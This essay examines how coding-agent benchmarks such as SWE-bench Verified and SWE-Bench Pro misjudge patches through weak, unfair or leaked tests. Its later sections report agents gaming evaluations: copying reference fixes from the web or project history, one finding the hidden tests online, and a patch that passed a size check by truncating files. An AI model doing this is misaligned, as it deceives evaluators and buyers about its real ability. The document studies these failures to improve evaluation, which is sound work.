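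Half of the 22 wrong patches passed even the full set of developer tests. Assuming the sample is typical, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of all passing patches are wrong and that resolve rates are 6.4 points too high (their abstract gives 6.2). Both estimates count every undecided patch as acceptable. If all of them were wrong, the same calculation would put the share of wrong patches at about 31%, so the result depends heavily on how one treats details the issue leaves out. The true share is probably much nearer 11%, since many of those details don't matter to anyone.

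In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a similar comparison to find 36 tasks with inadequate tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite. One comes from seaborn, a library for drawing charts. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing values in *x* or *y*, but the test covers only data with missing values in both. An IBM agent's patch removed the missing values from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. It passed the test but failed when only *x* had a missing value.

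UTBoost also found a fault in the grading script that SWE-bench uses to read test results from a log. The script misread entries that ran over two lines. In one Django task, it mistook a developer's comment, "Regression for #9362", for a test name. Such errors affected the stored test lists of 271 of the 500 Verified tasks. After correcting the script and adding their new tests, Yu and colleagues identified 345 wrong patches that had counted as passes on the two benchmarks. Eleven of 45 agents changed rank on Verified, but the changes in score were small. Amazon's agent fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, which turned its lead into a tie.

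### The password that was always text

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, March 2026) examined 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. Its new tests reject 2,184 of them (19.8%), while UTBoost's tests reject 105 (about 1%). Boxi Yu, the lead author of UTBoost, also worked on *SWE-ABS*.

SWE-ABS writes its tests in two stages. It first traces which code depends on the lines that the human fix changed, and writes tests that run this code. Then, to find gaps in these tests, a language model (GPT-5 in the main experiments) produces altered versions of the human fix that contain a subtle mistake but still pass the original tests. If an altered version also passes the new tests, the model writes another test to reject it.

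The attack caught bad patches in many more additional tasks than the extra coverage did. The initial batch of generated tests caught at least one bad patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for code the batch had not covered raised the number to 198, and adding the attack raised it to 251. This fits the EvalPlus result, where tests chosen for coverage also caught few errors.

A task from Django, a framework for building websites, shows how a blind spot works. When Django opens the command-line program of PostgreSQL, a database, it has to supply the user's password. The task is to pass the password through `PGPASSWORD`, an environment variable, which is a named setting that one program passes to another. Environment variables can hold only text, so the human fix stores `str(passwd)`, which turns a password entered as the number 12345 into the text "12345". One agent's patch stores `passwd`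 unchanged, so Python raises an error if the password is a number.

The original test uses the password "secret", which is already text, so a patch that leaves out the conversion to text still passes. The test runs the faulty line, so a coverage report would show nothing wrong. 25 patches left out the conversion and passed, including one from TRAE, the top-ranked agent. The SWE-ABS test uses a password that isn't text, and all 25 fail.

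The example also shows how hard it is to decide what counts as wrong. SWE-ABS describes the issue as a request for a new way of passing on the password, with no mention of numbers. A careful programmer would add the conversion because it takes little effort, but another might argue that a password in the settings file should be text in the first place. The missing conversion is a real weakness, but a much smaller one than SymPy accepting points that it should reject.

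TRAE's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first to fifth on the leaderboard. The 30 agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 points. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others. They suggest that training which rewards passing tests may encourage such shallow solutions. Scores on a sample of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks fell by a similar 16.5 points, so a benchmark can be harder for agents without having stronger tests.

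### When the new tests are wrong

Stronger tests can still be unfair. A language model that has read the human fix may write a test that requires the same error message or internal structure, which would reject good alternatives. SWE-ABS tries to prevent this by having a model look for such requirements and loosen them. Even so, when the team inspected the results for all 500 tasks, they found 53 in which the new tests were tied to the human fix.

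They corrected these tests before producing the figures above. With the original tests for the 53 tasks, they report 1,683 rejected patches (15.2% of the total) instead of 2,184, and an average drop in score of 11.2 points instead of 14.6. Most of the effect therefore remains without the corrections. It still relies on the team's judgement that the tests for the other 447 tasks were fair, and the password example suggests that some reviewers would have been more lenient.

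*TestJack* (October 2026) addresses the objection more directly. Its auditing agent breaks the task description into separate requirements, reads the patch and writes tests for requirements that the patch seems to violate. A test counts only if the patch fails it and the reference solution, written by a human, passes it. A reviewing agent then checks the test against the task description alone and rejects it if it requires anything that isn't in the description. The reference solution can therefore show that a test is passable, but it can't add requirements.

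TestJack examined 4,487 passing attempts by recent models on five benchmarks and rejected 1,545 of them, or 34.4%. It rejected 7.6% of the passing patches on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark whose makers wrote their own tests to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones. In one DeepSWE task, a test checked that one compressed file was smaller than another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patch passed by cutting the end off any file that was too long, which ruined the file.

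The figure for SWE-bench Verified may be low because its tasks are small and a short issue states few requirements that a patch could violate. It may also be low because a model that remembers the human fix from training tends to reproduce that fix's behaviour. Whatever the cause, the overall 34.4% does not apply to every coding benchmark.

TestJack criticises SWE-ABS for deriving its expectations from the human fix and for writing its tests before seeing what agents do. In TestJack's comparison on three of the benchmarks, SWE-ABS found only 9.9% of the attempts that TestJack's full audit had rejected, and the audit agreed with only about half of SWE-ABS's rejections. However, this comparison treats TestJack's own verdicts as correct, and both of TestJack's agents are language models. A cheaper version of TestJack, which reuses each new test on other attempts at the same task, rejected 64%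 of the passing attempts, and the full audit again supported only about half of those rejections.

The estimates for SWE-bench Verified look less contradictory once the different standards are set side by side.

| Study | Passing patches examined | A patch counts as wrong if | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, existing tests | 877 from three agents | It fails any of the project's own functional tests | 7.8% |
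| Wang and colleagues, with PatchDiff | The same 877, with 77 inspected by hand | It fails those tests, or a reviewer is certain that it's wrong | 11.0% (estimate) |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 from 30 agents | It fails a new test based on the human fix | 19.8%, or 15.2% without the corrected tasks |
| *TestJack* | 805 from GPT-5.6 Sol | It fails a new test based on the task description | 7.6% |

A reasonable working figure is that about one passing patch in ten is wrong. This matters a good deal near the top of a leaderboard. If an agent scores 80% and a tenth of its passes are false, 8 tasks in every 100 are false passes. Ignoring any correct patches that were marked as failures, the agent really failed 28 tasks, and the grader missed 8 of those failures, or 29%. At a score of 50%, with the same error rate, the grader would miss only 5 failures out of 55. False passes therefore make up a larger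 share of an agent's real failures as scores rise, and a buyer can learn very little from a lead of one or two points.

### Whether a maintainer would accept the code

A patch can fully resolve an issue and still be rejected because it duplicates existing code, ignores the project's conventions or would be hard to change later. In open-source projects, developers called maintainers review proposed changes and decide which ones to merge into the main code.

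In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four maintainers of SWE-bench Verified projects made this decision about AI patches. Two maintain scikit-learn, one maintains Sphinx and one maintains pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 patches covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

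The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, without being told which patches came from a person. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a reason. Unlike in their ordinary work, they didn't have the projects' automatic checks, which weren't available for such old versions of the code, so METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any.

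Reviewers disagree with one another, and a strict one may reject good patches no matter who wrote them. METR therefore mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these and wanted changes to the rest, though on average they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable.

METR used this 68% as the baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it:

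normalised score = acceptance rate / 68%.

If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its normalised score is 34/68 = 50%, which means they accept its patches half as often as they accepted the human patches. The automated grader's scores need no adjustment because every human patch passes its tests.

The maintainers' scores averaged 34.9 points below the automated grader's before this adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. These gaps imply that the models averaged just under 58% with the grader and about 23% with the maintainers, or about 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches even after allowing for noise, but its averages suggest a share closer to four in ten.

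The size of the gap is uncertain. The baseline comes from only 47 human patches, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR states that its margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The gap also varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest, where a single maintainer made every decision. But it appeared in all three projects and is too large for these uncertainties to explain.

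Maintainers chose between three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't fix the issue. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to passing them with only quality problems. This would look like progress in a resolve rate, but the maintainers' acceptance rate hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was well behind Anthropic's models.

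METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models' scores were still about half of what the grader gave them, so small requests for changes can't account for most of the gap.

METR points out that the agents had one attempt and no chance to revise, while a human contributor usually reads the reviewer's comments and tries again. Many of the complaints about style might disappear with better instructions or one round of feedback. The study shows that the models' first attempts often weren't acceptable, but not that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. It also shows that a resolve rate of 60% doesn't mean a project could merge 60% of the agent's patches unchanged.

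The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. METR's evidence on whether the gap is closing is weak. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's, with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend in either direction.

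Repeating the work of METR's maintainers for every new model would also be expensive. The obvious next step is for maintainers to write down their standards once, in a form a grader can apply.

### FrontierCode's attempt to grade mergeability

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes Cognition's benchmark FrontierCode, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers of these projects wrote the tasks, and each task took over 40 hours to write. The agent receives a short request and the project's guidelines, and has to work out the rest as a human contributor would.

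For each task, the maintainer writes a list of criteria and marks some as *blockers*, which a patch must meet to be merged. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Blockers can cover correctness, speed, or which files a patch may change. The other criteria cover things like readability.

The grader checks the agent's patch in several ways. Ordinary tests check what the code does. The agent must also write tests, which the grader runs on the original, broken code. They have to fail there, because a test that passes hasn't detected the bug. An automatic check limits how much of the project the patch changes, and a language model judges style. Another language model adapts the hidden tests to the names the agent has chosen, so that fewer good solutions fail because of a different function name. But this also lets the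 model alter the tests, or even the agent's code, before grading.

One task, from a C++ project, asks for a single function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to handle all warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the function, but for warnings of several lines it sent only the first line through it and printed the others directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way, but if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero.

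No test of the program's present behaviour would have caught this fault, which is the sort that makes software hard to maintain. Treating the patch as equal to one that does nothing is harsh, though, and another maintainer might have merged it with a comment. METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted. A written rubric removes the variation between reviews, but it does so by making one maintainer's preferences the standard.

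At launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version that scores a run as zero if a check flags it for looking up the solution online. The published figure is the average of five runs on each task, at the reasoning setting that gave the model its best result. Using each model's best setting slightly inflates its score.

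Cognition sells a coding agent, so it benefits if buyers believe that other benchmarks are unreliable and that the qualities it measures are the ones that matter. AI developers also use the results in their marketing. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about Cognition, promotes Claude Fable 5 partly by citing its FrontierCode result. These commercial interests don't make the scores wrong, and the involvement of outside maintainers is a strength. Cognition also asked the people who wrote each task to try to cheat their own rubric, and to write a valid solution unlike the reference one to check whether the grader would accept it.

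Cognition's accuracy claim for FrontierCode deserves more caution. The launch post puts the benchmark's rate of false passes 81% below SWE-Bench Pro's, but elsewhere applies the same figure to both false passes and false failures, and to "other leading benchmarks" in general. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that they don't leak into training data, and offers evaluations to model developers instead. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents outside researchers from examining the passing patches as they did for SWE-bench.

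## Checking whether the tests reject correct work

Hidden tests can also reject correct work, which makes a model look weaker than it is. When OpenAI reworked SWE-bench in 2024, it identified the two main causes: tests that are too specific to the human fix, and issues that don't describe everything the tests check. Its reviewers removed the tasks where they judged either fault to be serious, but an audit OpenAI published in February 2026 found that they had missed many such tasks.

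### A hidden name and two hidden bugs

One of the tasks they missed comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Pylint includes a program called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user had reported that pyreverse ignored type hints, the labels programmers add to show what kind of value a variable holds. Given the line `def __init__(self, a: str = None)`, the diagram failed to show that `a` is a string.

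The developer who fixed this issue wrote a helper function, `get_annotation`, in a utilities file. The issue never mentions the function, and a good fix doesn't need one with that name. But the test file imports `get_annotation` before running any tests. If the function doesn't exist, Python stops with an import error, none of the tests in the file run, and the grader counts them all as failures, even if the agent's fix gets every diagram right. OpenAI calls such tests *narrow* because they accept only one way of writing the fix.

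A *wide* test checks behaviour that the task description leaves out. OpenAI's example is a SymPy function, `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)`, which looks for numbers *x* such that *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A user noticed that it missed the solution *x* = 0 whenever *a* is a multiple of *p*. For instance, with *a* = 289, *n* = 5 and *p* = 17, both 0⁵ and 289 leave no remainder when divided by 17, but the function didn't return 0. One extra check in the code fixes this.

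The human developer's pull request fixed three reported issues and also made the function work when *p* isn't prime. SWE-bench Verified gives the agent only the report about the missing solution, but the tests cover all three fixes. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that bug and then failed the tests for the other two. A very thorough agent might have noticed the other bugs, but it could not have discovered the name `get_annotation`, however careful it was.

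In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) measured the effect of hidden names on results in SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded coding assignments. In 25 of them, at least one test depended on a name or file path that the description didn't give and an agent couldn't infer. The units of code with such a test failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar units without one. The affected units might just have been harder, so Ding also removed single hidden names from the reference solution. The tests then failed to compile in 126 of 128 cases, even though the rest of the code was the maintainers' own.

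How often this happens seems to depend on how the benchmark was built. Ding examined four other benchmarks. A third or more of the tasks had the problem in those that used release notes or summaries written by a language model as task descriptions, but almost none did in those where people had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests.

### How many Verified tasks are unfair

For its February audit, OpenAI ran its model o3 on SWE-bench Verified 64 times and picked out the 138 tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found that 59.4% of these tasks had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. That works out at 82 tasks, of which 49 had narrow tests, 26 had wide tests and 7 had other faults.

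The 59.4% applies only to tasks that OpenAI chose because a strong model kept failing them. An unfair test is one reason a strong model might fail, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower.

The 82 unfair tasks are 16.4% of all 500. If the engineers' judgement is right, this is a minimum, because some of the other 362 tasks are probably unfair too. Although o3 solved those tasks reliably, it may have met some unfair requirements by reproducing the human fix from its training data. If 5% of them were unfair, the total would be about 100 tasks, or 20%.

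METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the maintainer study in the previous section, reports a much lower figure. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the automated grader, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue (3.7%) where the grader had rejected a valid patch.

OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject good work, while METR counted good work that the tests had in fact rejected. A patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong, in which case METR wouldn't count it. METR's patches came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, so they couldn't have included either of OpenAI's two examples. The models that wrote them were released in 2024 and 2025 and still made plenty of real mistakes. METR also states that it didn't select the 31 patches at random, but took them from a pilot and a later check. Even in a random sample, one case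 in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.

The maintainers also applied a high standard, accepting only about 40% of the patches that had passed the tests. If a quarter of the 27 failed patches really did fix the issue, and the maintainers accepted 40% of those too, they would approve about three. Finding one instead wouldn't be surprising. METR's result is some evidence that most failures by these older models were genuine, but the sample is too small to show that the tests were fair.

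### The audits of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro was meant to be better protected against tests that reject correct work. Deng and colleagues report that the professional engineers who clarified its task descriptions also removed ambiguous tests and confirmed that every task was solvable. The day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February, a programmer who had audited 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks with Claude's help publicly warned against switching to it.

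Most of the faults that audit found were tests that checked too little. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, was meant to let users register with an invitation and no email address, but both relevant tests supplied an email address.

Another task has tests that only a wrong solution can pass. It comes from Flipt, a tool developers use to switch features of their software on and off. Flipt has an operator called `isnotoneof`, which should be true when a value is missing from a list, but Flipt's developers mistakenly made it work exactly like the opposite operator, `isoneof`. The benchmark's tests date from before they corrected this. The tests look for the value 3 in the list [5, 3.14159, 4] and require `isnotoneof` to be false, so an agent passes only if it repeats the bug.

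In July, OpenAI published its own audit of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Two separate reviews of the flagged tasks followed. In one, AI agents explored the project's code and ran its tests several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. In the other, five engineers examined each task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. The estimate of about 30% that led OpenAI to withdraw its recommendation lies between these figures.

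Some of the faults were very small. In an Open Library task about tables of contents, the example output in the description has one space before a vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that copies the example exactly fails.

The human count may be higher partly because the engineers first formed a view from the description, the tests and the gold patch, whereas the agents worked inside the repository, where nearby code often clarifies what a description leaves unclear. The filter could also have missed faults, since neither review covered the 445 tasks it didn't flag.

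OpenAI had a commercial reason to be unhappy with the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests in a ranking by Artificial Analysis. But anyone can check a mismatch between one space and two, and OpenAI had itself promoted the benchmark five months earlier.

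Datacurve, the company behind the competing benchmark DeepSWE, tried to measure these errors directly. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, it ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 30 from DeepSWE, then had a model judge whether each patch really worked. According to the judge, SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected correct work 24% of the time and accepted wrong work 8.5% of the time. For DeepSWE the figures were 1.1% and 0.3%. It isn't clear whether the 24% is a share of the correct patches or of all runs. The near-perfect result for Datacurve's own benchmark is hard to reconcile with *TestJack*, which rejected 43.5% of the passing attempts on DeepSWE. Datacurve's judge was probably too lenient, TestJack's too strict, or both.

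### Scores above the supposed ceiling

The best SWE-Bench Pro score that OpenAI cites in its audit is 80.3%, which LLM Reference, a site that collects published results, lists for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That is above 70%, which seems to be the highest honest score possible if 30% of the tasks are broken, as the same audit estimates.

About 512 of the 731 tasks (70%) are sound, and the other 219 are broken. The model passed about 587 tasks (80.3%), so even if it passed every sound task, at least 75 of its passes were on broken ones. If it passed 90% of the sound tasks, which is more realistic, that number rises to 126, more than half of the broken tasks.

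Some of the tasks OpenAI counted as broken can still be passed. Their tests check too little, which makes them easier to pass than they should be. These tasks made up 4.1% of the benchmark in the agent review and 9.4% in the human review. Counting them as passable explains part of the puzzle.

| | Agent review | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks not judged broken | 531 | 482 |
| Tasks broken because the tests check too little | about 30 | about 69 |
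| Tasks a model could fairly be expected to pass | 561 | 551 |
| Passes at a score of 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
| Passes still to explain, at least | 26 | 36 |

The last row is a minimum because no model passes every task that it could, and because the engineers often found several faults in one task, so some of the 69 may have an unfair test as well as a missing one. Scores have also risen since. Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, lists a reported 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 in September. If that score is for the same 731 tasks, the model passed about 657 of them, and around 100 of those passes still need explaining.

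Leaked answers account for some of the excess passes. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its ranking in June because some models had copied the solution from the project's history. When the company Cursor closed off that history and restricted web access, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, according to Hyrax (2026). The lower score is about 534 of 731 tasks, which is still more than 512 but fewer than the 551 or 561 in the table, so weak tests and copying could together explain the whole excess. But that would require the model to have solved nearly every solvable task, and I would be wary of assuming it did.

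An agent could plausibly guess what the tests require in some tasks but not in others. The pylint tests import `get_visibility` from the same file as `get_annotation`, so an agent that follows the project's naming habits might guess the right name. But an agent is unlikely to print two spaces after reading an example with one.

The reviewers may also have been too quick to call a task broken. They had to decide whether an agent could reasonably infer a missing detail, and a capable agent may infer more than a reviewer expects. The excess over the ceiling would disappear if less than about 20% of the benchmark consisted of tasks that a correct solution can't pass. The agent review's figure is not much higher, at 23% after subtracting the weak tests.

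The result of the same calculation for SWE-bench Verified is harder to explain. Removing the 82 faulty tasks leaves 418, which sets a ceiling of 83.6%. On the leaderboard in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), 17 entries score higher. Claude Opus 5 leads with 97.0%, or 485 passes, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had judged nearly or completely impossible. Weak tests don't explain these passes, because the audit was looking at tests that reject too much. Even if Opus 5 passed all 26 tasks with wide tests and the 7 with other faults, it must also have passed at least 34 of the 49 with narrow tests, which require particular details of the human fix.

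Some of those details were probably easier to infer than the engineers thought. But memorisation is the most likely explanation for many of the 34, because the fixes have been public for years and OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some of them from memory (see the next section).

### What an unfair test rewards

Unfair tests distort comparisons between models, because a model that has memorised the maintainer's choice can pass where an equally skilled one fails. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and implemented it because the hidden tests would check for it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

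Suppose two models each solve 376 (90%) of the 418 sound Verified tasks. The first has not memorised any of the original fixes and passes 8 of the 82 unfair tasks by guessing. The second has memorised many of the fixes and passes 66. Their overall scores are 76.8% and 88.4%. A buyer would pay more for the second model because of its lead of more than 11 points, although the two are equally good at fixing bugs they haven't seen before.

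The effect is sometimes smaller. On SWE-Milestone, Ding found that the affected tests favoured agents that reproduced the original names, but removing those tests left the leaderboard order much the same. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should publish the hidden requirements its tests assume, along with a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The two models above would each have a second score of 90%.

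## Checking whether the model already had the answer

A model that has memorised the human fix, or an agent that finds it online during a task, can pass both fair and unfair tests, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new problems. People often call both cases contamination, but they leave different signs and need different remedies.

Contamination happens during training, so cutting off the agent's internet connection doesn't prevent it, and a transcript of the run may show only that the agent found the right file quickly. Evaluators can avoid it by using tasks that are unpublished or newer than the model's training data. With run-time retrieval, the transcript usually records the page or file that held the answer, and an evaluator can block access to it. New tasks don't prevent retrieval, because a fix that a project made last month is also public.

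### Drawing memorised fixes out of a model

For its February 2026 review of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the tasks. GPT-5 had each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and it had 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce them. It could vary its questions, the other model's instructions and the opening words of the reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much task-specific information the reply added beyond the prompt, and GPT-5 adapted its approach. If the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

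All three models reproduced details of a gold patch or a task description, but some of OpenAI's examples are stronger evidence than others. In the clearest one, Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task's ID. It described the bug, which was that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break, and wrote out the fix with the correct file and line numbers. The ID contains only the project's name and a number, so these details must have come from training.

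When asked about a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted four lines of code that the fix had removed and the comment above them. Those lines were in the old version of the project, which every agent receives with the task, and the question had already mentioned what the change was for. The answer shows that Opus had memorised some of Astropy's source code, but it's weaker evidence that Opus had memorised the fix.

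GPT-5.2's answer about Django's login function nearly matched the gold patch, though OpenAI describes it as exact. The prompt contained the task's ID and part of its description, that Django shouldn't query the database when `username` is `None`. GPT-5.2 produced the condition `if username is None or password is None`, the second half of which was not in the prompt. But it put this check two statements too early, before Django looks for a login name supplied under another label, such as an email address, so nobody could have logged in to a site that works this way. GPT-5.2 had evidently learned something about the fix, but a patch copied from that memory might well have failed the older tests.

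The `edit_only` case from the previous section involves a different kind of memory. A model can learn from Django's release notes when a parameter was added, without seeing SWE-bench, and that knowledge is useful to anyone who works with Django. Removing every copy of the benchmark from the training data would not remove this knowledge.

OpenAI ran the same probe on SWE-Bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases, none of which included a complete gold patch. It didn't publish the share of tasks affected on either benchmark.

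*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of SWE-bench Verified has leaked to models. Human experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece and judged whether its replies contained details that weren't yet in the prompt. Every model tested showed clear evidence of a leak on more than 65% of tasks, and gave parts of the patch or the tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is safer to use, because the 65% figure includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function.

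A model can often work out which file contains a bug without having seen the fix. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) gave models the text of an issue, without access to the repository, and asked them to name the file. It reports accuracy of up to 76% and suggests that memorisation may be part of the reason for rising scores. But bug reports often quote error messages that name the file, and someone who knows Django well could guess many of the others. The result shows that models know the benchmark's 12 projects well, an advantage they wouldn't have on a company's private code.

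### What recall shows about a score

A model that can recite a fix has almost certainly seen it, but it may not have needed the fix to pass. Suppose a model has memorised the patches for 90 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and would have solved 72 of those anyway. Memory then adds at most 18 passes, or 3.6 percentage points.

A model that can't recite a fix may still have seen it. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may remember the idea behind a fix and write it differently, or may arrive at the same patch by reasoning from the issue. Comparing a model's patch with the human one can therefore miss memorisation or wrongly suggest it, especially with agents, whose patches change a lot over a long run.

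Chen and colleagues got closer to measuring the effect on scores by disguising the projects. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, changed the order of definitions, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for instance, might become `LedgerSuite`. They left the bug and the tests unchanged. Scores for the four models they tested fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Where they tested each change separately, renaming accounted for most of the fall. The model with the 14.4-point fall was run only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of a leak.

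In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions to fix the original project and 217 to fix the disguised one, but submitted the same patch both times. Its familiarity with Django let it search the right model files straight away in the original and find the faulty code almost at once, whereas in the disguised version it had to explore.

Odd names could also make a project harder for anyone to read. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks from after GPT-5.4-mini's release, which it can't have memorised. The model passed 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This is encouraging, but chance could easily hide a loss among so few passes. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its passes on Verified, and losing a quarter here would have meant only four or five tasks.

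Wu and colleagues instead removed the tasks that a model had probably seen. To test whether a project was in the training data, they asked the model to complete unusual snippets of the project's code. They then checked whether the fix was still in the project at the model's training cutoff. Without these tasks, the ten leading entries lost more than 20% of their resolve rate on medium-difficulty tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, medium-difficulty tasks are those that take one to four hours. There are at most 45 of them, and fewer after filtering. The remaining tasks are also unusual because, in most of them, the project later removed or rewrote the fix.

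Wu and colleagues found that the loss shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, and infer that newer models generalise better. OpenAI concluded the opposite, that gains on Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. Both could be right. A strong model can solve most ordinary tasks without having seen them, so memory adds less to its score. But the last few points come largely from tasks with unfair tests, which a model may be able to pass only from memory. If so, contamination would account for little of a score of 75% but much of the difference between 85% and 95%.

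### Benchmarks that collect fresh tasks

The most direct way to avoid contamination is to test a model on problems that didn't exist when it was trained. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live do this by continually collecting new issues from GitHub. Chen and colleagues used the 110 tasks in SWE-rebench's March 2026 set as a check.

A model may score low on fresh tasks because they are harder, so a low score alone doesn't show that another benchmark is contaminated. GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on Verified and 17.27% on the fresh set, but people had screened the Verified tasks, many of which are small, and the two sets come from different projects. The gap of nearly 30 points reflects both memory and difficulty, and the disguise experiment suggests that difficulty accounts for more of it.

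Fresh task sets also become outdated as new models are trained. Tasks from March are new to a model trained in January but not to one trained in June, so the benchmark needs a new set, and the two models' scores then come from different problems. The sets are also small. If a system solves half of 110 tasks, its score has a standard error of nearly five percentage points. Chen and colleagues add that fresh benchmarks cover a limited range of issues. Fresh benchmarks are most useful as a check on a larger benchmark. If one model leads another on the old tasks but trails it on the new ones, a buyer should trust the old result less.

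### Looking up the fix during the test

In June 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published Jain's study of run-time retrieval, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An auditing model read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum reasoning setting, one for each public task in SWE-Bench Pro. The auditor saw the problem and everything the agent did, but not whether the run had passed. It judged that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs.

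In 57% of all runs, the agent found the accepted code change or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the project's history, which came with the task and still included the later fix. One agent found a copy of the benchmark online, including the hidden tests and the reference fix.

An agent may start looking for an existing fix because something in the task suggests that the bug is old. One task in SWE-bench Multilingual, a version of SWE-bench covering several programming languages, concerns a 2019 bug in `jq`, a data-processing tool. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of `jq` installed on the test machine, but that copy was newer than the fix and worked correctly. The agent inferred that somebody had already fixed the bug and went looking for the solution.

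Cursor then repeated the runs with the later history removed and internet access blocked, except for approved sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, the drop mentioned in the previous section. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, lost less than one point.

Jain concludes that newer and more sophisticated models do this far more often. That fits the Claude models in the study, but the effect was generally smaller for OpenAI's GPT models. Attempts also became more frequent when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping. Closing these routes lowered Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Multilingual by between 3.8 and 5.2 points at the low, medium and high reasoning settings, and by 9.1 points at the maximum setting.

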